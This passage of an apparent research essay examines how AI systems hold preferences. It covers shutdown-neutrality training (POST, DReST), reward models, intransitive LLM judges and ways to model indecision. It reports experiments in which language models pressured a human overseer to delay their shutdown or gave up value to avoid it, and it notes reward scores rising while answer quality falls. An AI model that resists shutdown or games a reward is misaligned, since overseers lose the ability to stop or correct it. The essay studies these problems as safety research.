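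Cullen and colleagues intend POST as a backstop for agents that have learned the wrong goals and might not care about such requests. They expect POST to be easier to train than good goals, because the condition is simple and trainers can observe a run's length directly. They have not yet tested this. Thorstad replies that an agent with imperfect goals may still care enough about people to avoid causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. If he is right, POST may be an unnecessarily burdensome precaution, but it could still work.

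### A missing preference or a habit of randomising

Thornley and colleagues define an agent as lacking a preference between two options if it chooses between them randomly. The trained agents meet this definition for lengths, but so would a model that follows one noisy utility and picks a kayak over a horse 70% of the time. Cullen and colleagues argue that someone who preferred one option would be irrational to choose the other 30% of the time. But single-utility models allow for this kind of error, so the argument does not rule them out.

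Sweetening can't settle the matter either. A model that has learned to toss a coin between the best short option and the best long one will ignore improvements, and so will one that draws a ranking at random with either short or long runs first. The possibilities differ more when the model can change its chance of late shutdown:

| What the model has learned | Chooses the change if it makes every outcome worse | Chooses the change if it makes every outcome better |
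|---|---|---|
| A gap, with Neutrality | Never | Always |
| To toss a coin when length is involved | Half the time | Half the time |
| To draw a ranking that puts short or long runs first | Half the time | Half the time |
| To avoid any option that alters shutdown | Never | Never |

In the first language-model experiment, DReST training made the model less likely to influence a human overseer to delay shutdown. The rate fell from 91% to 47%, but 47% is close to what a coin toss or a randomly drawn ranking would produce.

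The revised experiments are better evidence of a gap. Qwen usually refused to give anything up to change the chances, favoured changing them when this improved every outcome, and was close to evenly split when the change was free. Llama was reluctant to change them even when every outcome would improve, so it had probably learned in part to avoid options that mention altering shutdown.

The first model's explanations don't help much. When it pressed the button, the reason it gave was the more valuable coin, and when it didn't, the reason was that pressing would waste an opportunity. It gave these reasons after its answer, and having no preference was never among the reasons in the published examples.

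It would be useful to test DReST-trained models on choices unrelated to shutdown. If the training also made a model choose more randomly between a kayak and a horse, it would have taught a general habit of randomising. Longer tasks could show whether the pattern holds when no prompt lists the lengths and scores, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a way to turn recorded agent runs into shutdown tests. Researchers could also continue training the same models with an ordinary reward that favours longer runs. If the models soon began giving something up to delay shutdown again, developers would have to keep training them to lack a preference between run lengths.

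## What each model implies for reward modelling

Developers rarely use methods like DReST, which train a language model to lack preferences. More often they collect comparisons between answers, fit a reward model that gives each answer a single score, and train the language model to give answers that score highly. The comparisons reflect the preferences of the people or models that made them (the annotators), and these may differ in structure from the trained model's preferences. Annotators may disagree with each other or have preferential gaps, but the reward model can still learn a complete ranking from their data. A language model trained on that ranking may choose inconsistently between a kayak and a horse, because the reward model only scored its answers to prompts.

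### How comparisons become one score

Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe the standard procedure. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers, and picks the better answer. The reward model, usually a language model that outputs a number instead of text, gives each answer a score r. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, so for each comparison, training reduces the loss

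−ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 0.13 if the winner's score is higher by 2. If annotators choose X over Y in a share p of comparisons, the best-fitting score difference is the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose one answer to a prompt is short and another is detailed. Half the annotators pick the short one 90% of the time, and the other half pick the detailed one 90% of the time. Each group on its own would produce a score difference of 2.2, but in opposite directions. The reward model learns from the pooled data, in which each answer wins half the time, so it gives them equal scores. Quite different annotators could produce the same tie:

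| Annotators | Share of choices for the short answer | Difference in scores |
|---|---|---|
| All find the answers equally good and pick at random | 50% | 0 |
| All are torn between brevity and detail, and pick at random | 50% | 0 |
| Half prefer the short answer and half the detailed one | 50% | 0 |
| 60% prefer the short answer and 40% the detailed one | 58% | 0.32 |

In the second row, the annotators have a preferential gap. The reward model treats their choices as noise around equal scores, much as the observer in Benavoli and colleagues' example mistakes a rational person's forced choices for errors. The scores also can't represent cycles. If X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each two-thirds of the time, the best fit gives all three the same score.

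The developer then trains the language model to maximise its average reward minus a penalty, β times a measure of how far its answer probabilities have moved from the original ones (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The best possible result gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is its original probability. Suppose the original model gave the short and detailed answers equally often, and 60% of annotators prefer the short one. With β = 1, the trained model gives the short answer 58% of the time, which matches the annotators' choices. With β = 0.1, it does so 96% of the time. Without a penalty it always gives the short answer, a result that Raheja and Pochhi discuss under the name "preference collapse". A near-tie between opposed groups can therefore have large effects, because a slight majority may decide almost every answer.

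The formula can also be solved for the reward. Any model that gives every answer a positive probability is optimal for the reward β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π(y) is the model's probability of giving answer y. Direct preference optimisation uses this fact to train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Because such a reward always exists, finding one is no evidence that the trained model has a single utility across different prompts.

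### Cycles among language-model judges

Language models also judge other models' answers. A common way to rank AI systems is to have a judge compare each system's answers with those of one baseline system. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the choice of baseline affects the ranking. They used 20 systems and two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both now several generations old. The judges saw each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results.

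GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on about 4% of instructions when the three systems differed clearly in quality, and about 8% when they were closely matched. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the figure was 21% to 23% in every case, not far below the 25% that coin tosses would produce. Reversing the order of the answers changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three choices on over 96% of instructions, so position bias probably explains most of its intransitive preferences. But GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes intransitive even on instructions where the order made no difference.

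When each of the 20 systems served as the baseline in turn, only a fifth of them kept the same rank throughout. Xu and colleagues attribute the changes in rank to intransitive judgements, but a transitive judge could produce them too, through a Condorcet cycle in which the instructions act as voters. Suppose a judge ranks systems A, B and C in the order A, B, C on one instruction, B, C, A on another and C, A, B on a third. With A as the baseline, C beats A on two of the three instructions and B beats A on one, so the ranking is C, A, B. With B as the baseline, the ranking is A, B, C.

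Xu and colleagues found no outright cycles between whole systems after averaging over both orders. In their example of a milder violation, GPT-4-Turbo's answers beat GPT-4o's 50% of the time, GPT-4o's beat Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time, and GPT-4-Turbo's beat Claude 3 Opus's 72% of the time. From the first two figures, the Bradley–Terry model would predict 68% for the third. The figures also violate strong stochastic transitivity if GPT-4-Turbo won half of its comparisons with GPT-4o or slightly fewer, but not if it won slightly more, and the rounded 50% doesn't show which.

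Comparing every system with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to all the results stops the ranking from depending on one baseline. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on answers, from 95.0% to 96.4%. However, the scores average over any cycles without removing them.

The amount of intransitivity also depends on how researchers turn a judge's output into a verdict. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tried several methods on sets of three answers, with the judges explaining their reasoning first:

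| Method | Intransitive sets, Llama-3.1-8B | Intransitive sets, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Take the likeliest verdict in each order, then combine the two | 23.4% | 2.6% |
| Average the probabilities over both orders, then take a verdict | 4.0% | 0.7% |
| Score each answer separately and compare the average scores | 0%, by construction | 0%, by construction |

The first method records a tie when swapping the order of the two responses reverses the verdict. Wang and colleagues count a set as intransitive if A+ beats A while B ties with both. This is the sweetening pattern, so some of the 23.4% may not be cycles. Position bias explains the ties more simply than a preferential gap does, because the small Llama model often changes its verdict when the order changes.

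Cycles can do more damage when a judge's comparisons become training data. Suppose a judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. If the data contain only the first two comparisons, a reward model will rank X first and Z last. If they contain only the last two, it will rank Y first and X last. The answer the language model learns to give then depends on which pairs the developer included.

In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to filter such conflicts out of the data that one judge, Qwen2.5-Max, supplied to train a smaller one. In Qwen2.5-Max's comparisons, 68% of answers belonged to a loop of preferences, sometimes including ties. One loop can include many answers, so this is not the share of judgements that were inconsistent. Filtering removed about a fifth of the data and reduced the share of answers in loops from 64.3% to 50.5% for the smaller judge, but its agreement with human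 annotators improved by only 0.6%.

The filter can also turn a gap into a preference. Within each loop, it ranks answers by their number of wins and counts a tie as a win for both. If A+ beats A, and B ties with both, A+ and B have two wins each and A has one. The filter therefore ranks B above A and removes the verdicts that contradict this ranking.

### Separating conflict from indifference

The simplest change to the reward model is to allow ties. In a 1967 extension of the Bradley–Terry model, X wins with probability σ(r(X) − r(Y) − t), Y wins with probability σ(r(Y) − r(X) − t), and the remaining comparisons are ties. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues that applied such models to language-model training and found that ignoring ties made learning worse.

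Each answer still has only one score, so a tie counts as evidence that two scores are close. If annotators prefer A+ to A but say that B ties with both, those ties pull the scores of A+ and A together. When Xu and colleagues let their judges declare ties, position bias and intransitivity also increased.

Flanigan and Si propose keeping the evidence for each option separate. In their model, one person has several priorities, each with a weight. When she compares X with Y, s⁺ is the weighted sum of X's advantages, and s⁻ is the weighted sum of Y's:

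- If s⁺ + s⁻ is below a threshold, she is indifferent, because little that she cares about is at stake.
- If s⁺ + s⁻ reaches the threshold but the difference between s⁺ and s⁻ is less than a fraction τ of their sum, she is in conflict.
- Otherwise, she prefers the option with more evidence in its favour.

A person might be indifferent about whether a runaway trolley hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich, but conflicted about whether it hits their mother or a thousand strangers. Flanigan and Si show that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case in which both thresholds are zero and each choice can be judged on each priority independently of the other choices.

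The flats show how the model handles sweetening. Let size and location have equal weights, let τ be 0.25, and let the threshold for indifference be very low:

| Choice | Evidence for the first | Evidence for the second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1.0 | 1.0 | Conflict |
| A+ or B | 1.1 | 0.9 | Conflict |
| A+ or A | 0.2 | 0 | Prefers A+ |
| A or D | 0.75 | 0.25 | Prefers A |

The earlier rule required one flat to be at least as good in both respects, so it left A and D unranked. This model ranks them but still reproduces the sweetening pattern. With the threshold for indifference at zero, it is a multi-utility representation. She weakly prefers X to Y exactly when X's total is at least as high as Y's however each weight is raised or lowered by up to 25%. If τ is 1, a weight can fall to zero, and the model reduces to the earlier rule.

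Flanigan and Si tested the effect of forced choices by simulating people who compared candidates for a resource, and a learner that estimated from those comparisons how much weight people gave each feature. There were five candidates with five features each. When simulated people were undecided but had to answer, they tossed a coin, followed their most important priority or picked the candidate most like themselves. A learner that assumed Bradley–Terry choices misestimated the weights by 14% to 24% of the maximum possible error. Decisions based on those weights lost only 0.5% to 2.6% of the available value on average, but 17% to 39% in the worst case.

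Learning was much faster when people could report indecision. At one intermediate level of indecision, the total error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014. It was 0.16 when people made forced choices exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and 0.34 when the learner discarded undecided answers. Discarding these answers can bias the estimates permanently, which is a reason to worry about studies that drop answers naming neither item, such as Chawla and colleagues'.

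Distinguishing conflict from indifference had almost no effect on the speed of learning, so a single "undecided" answer would have been enough in this setting. The distinction still matters for how developers use the results, because they can settle indifference however they like, whereas in a conflict either choice loses something important.

These results assume that people report indecision accurately, but real annotators might say "undecided" to save effort. Indecision does seem common, at least in hard cases. In interviews about who should receive a kidney, 18 of 20 participants showed signs of indecision, such as arguing back and forth or saying the choice was difficult.

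Flanigan and Si also describe preferences that single comparisons miss even when people are never undecided. Suppose a woman must divide two equal benefits between a relative and a stranger. Above all, she wants each of them to get one, but she also has a slight bias towards her relative. If an experimenter asks who should get one benefit without saying who gets the other, her main priority favours neither person, so her answers will show only the bias. A system that learns from those answers will then give both benefits to the relative, which is almost the worst outcome by her own priorities. A reward model that scores one answer at a time could similarly miss a preference for balance across many answers.

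### Finding hidden groups of annotators

If annotators fall into different types, a developer can fit a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, as Chawla and colleagues did, with separate scores for each type. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes methods that estimate the types while training a separate language model for each, but notes that pairwise comparisons may not contain enough information to identify the types. A distributional reward model, which gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one, has a similar difficulty.

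Suppose half the annotators in one population rank three answers X, Y, Z from best to worst, and the other half rank them Z, Y, X. In a second population, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, so no number of separate pairwise comparisons can distinguish them. But if each annotator ranks all three answers, Y is never ranked top in the first population and is ranked top a third of the time in the second.

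The problem arises because the shares of the six possible rankings of three answers have five independent values, while the three pairs supply only three frequencies. Raheja and Pochhi state more generally that pairwise comparisons cannot identify the distribution of annotator types, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* credits Chidambaram and colleagues with the argument for collecting such rankings.

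Rankings of three answers are not always enough either. Four answers can be ranked in 24 ways, so there are 23 independent shares to estimate, but the four possible sets of three supply at most 20 independent frequencies. Developers therefore have to make assumptions about the types or ask for longer rankings.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about which annotator made which choice, no method that minimises an average loss can consistently estimate how much the score difference between two responses varies across annotators. Suppose half the annotators have scores that are exactly the negatives of the other half's. The annotators then split evenly on every pair of responses, whether the scores differ by 0.1 or by 10. Any spread that a distributional reward model estimates from such data must therefore come from the model's assumptions.

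Just recording which annotator made each comparison would help, because in the first of the two populations everyone who picks X over Y also picks Y over Z, but in the second only a third do. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) also considers repeating questions and letting annotators abstain. Repeats can show whether a disagreement lasts, and abstentions can reveal indecision that forced choices hide.

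The same limits apply when the annotator is a language model that draws a ranking at random. Asking it to rank three options in one reply would reveal more about the rankings it draws than asking about pairs separately. Chawla and colleagues fitted several rankings to language models using counts of pairwise wins, so those rankings depend partly on the assumption that each component has the Bradley–Terry form.

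### Scoring pairs and training without a ranking

Fishburn's skew-symmetric representation has a counterpart in reward modelling. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, first posted in 2024, give each answer a list of numbers instead of one score. With two numbers per answer, the score for X over Y is

s(X, Y) = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁,

and X wins with probability σ(s(X, Y)). If the second number is 1 for every answer, this is the Bradley–Terry model. If three answers lie at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, they form a cycle in which each beats the next 70% of the time. Longer lists can represent any pattern of preferences between finitely many answers.

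Zhang and colleagues compared this model with ordinary reward models of the same size. In RewardBench, one of their tests, a reward model picks the better of two answers. AlpacaEval measures how often a trained language model's answers beat those of a reference model.

| Test | Single score | Pair score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on four data sets built from cycles | 50% to 63% | 100% |
| RewardBench accuracy, 2-billion-parameter model | 74.9% | 82.3% |
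| RewardBench accuracy, 8-billion-parameter model | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| AlpacaEval win rate after training with the 8-billion-parameter reward model | 38.6% | 41.5% |
| The same, with a correction for answer length | 40.4% | 39.0% |

A single score can get at most two of the three pairs in a three-way cycle right. If all pairs are equally common, the 63% accuracy of single scores on cycles is therefore close to the best they can do, though Zhang and colleagues describe it as no better than random guessing. They built the data sets for this test to contain cycles, so the results show that pair scores can represent cycles, but not that cycles are common in real feedback.

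The improvement on RewardBench probably has little to do with cycles. Each question is a single pair with one correct answer, so a single score could in principle rank every pair correctly. The richer output may be easier to train, especially for the smaller model, which improved much more.

The effect on the trained language models is less encouraging. Pair scores led to higher ordinary win rates than single scores in all 12 comparisons, which covered two training methods, two sizes of reward model and three rounds of training. When win rates were corrected for answer length, pair scores led to lower ones in ten of the 12. In the last two rows of the table, answers averaged 3,249 tokens (words or parts of words) with pair scores and 1,969 with single scores, so much of the apparent improvement may come from longer answers.

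Pair scores don't say which answer is best, so training with them needs a different goal. In 2023, Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. A policy here is a set of probabilities for the language model's possible answers. In symbols, the aim is to find

max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′).

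This is the maximal lottery of voting theory, so it exists even when preferences contain cycles. But in a three-way cycle, any single answer a user receives would lose to one of the others.

Nash learning handles cycles but does not help outvoted groups. In the earlier example, the short answer wins 58% of comparisons when 60% of annotators prefer it. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the unbeaten policy always gives the short answer, as would a policy that maximises a single reward.

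The method is also more complicated to run, since the language model has to train against an opponent, often an earlier version of itself. Zhang and colleagues prove convergence for their version only for the average of all the policies produced during training. Raheja and Pochhi cite a more recent method, EGPO, whose final policy converges.

### The case for keeping one score

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang objects to choosing by a single reward function. Such a function presupposes completeness, so an agent that maximises it cannot recognise a preferential gap, which Wang calls a hard choice. Keeping several objectives separate isn't enough to solve this. An algorithm can list the options for which every alternative that is better on one objective is worse on another. But the list doesn't show whether the agent is indifferent between two options or has a preferential gap. Three apples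 and four oranges could be listed alongside one apple and seven oranges in either case.

Wang is right that one reward score cannot show this difference. The claim seems too strong if it covers every optimising system, because Flanigan and Si's learner estimates someone's weights numerically and can then predict when she will be in conflict. Wang suggests an ensemble, or group of models, as a possible solution. Its members' scores might diverge on hard choices, but they might also diverge because the models had little training data on a topic. Sweetening one option or collecting more data could help to separate these causes.

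The best argument for a single score is that a language model has to give some answer, even when the annotators' preferences leave several answers unranked. If those preferences are transitive, Szpilrajn's theorem guarantees that some single score never ranks an answer below one that the annotators consider worse. Such a score doesn't show which choices were hard, but the language model can pick an answer without that information.

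Single scores also save computation, because ranking ten answers takes ten scores, whereas comparing every pair in both orders takes 90 comparisons. The scores often predict preferences well. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests on RewardBench, GPT-4o was right 88.0% of the time when it scored answers separately and 90.5% when it compared them directly. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B did better with separate scores, at 79.3% compared with 74.2%.

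These averages are less reassuring when a developer optimises strongly for the score. Raheja and Pochhi describe that a language model's reward can keep rising as training moves it further from the original model, while the real quality of its answers peaks and then falls. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, the large losses were in the worst cases. Checking a single score on typical pairs of answers could therefore miss the choices where the score does the most harm.

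Developers can still make the difficult trade-offs explicit before they settle on a score. Wang describes a study of liver transplants that simulated hundreds of allocation rules and recorded their effects on deaths, regional inequality and transport. The researchers set aside any rule that did worse than another on some measures and better on none, and left policymakers to choose among the rest. One candidate rule ranked patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance. It would use a single score for each decision, once people had openly chosen how much distance should count.
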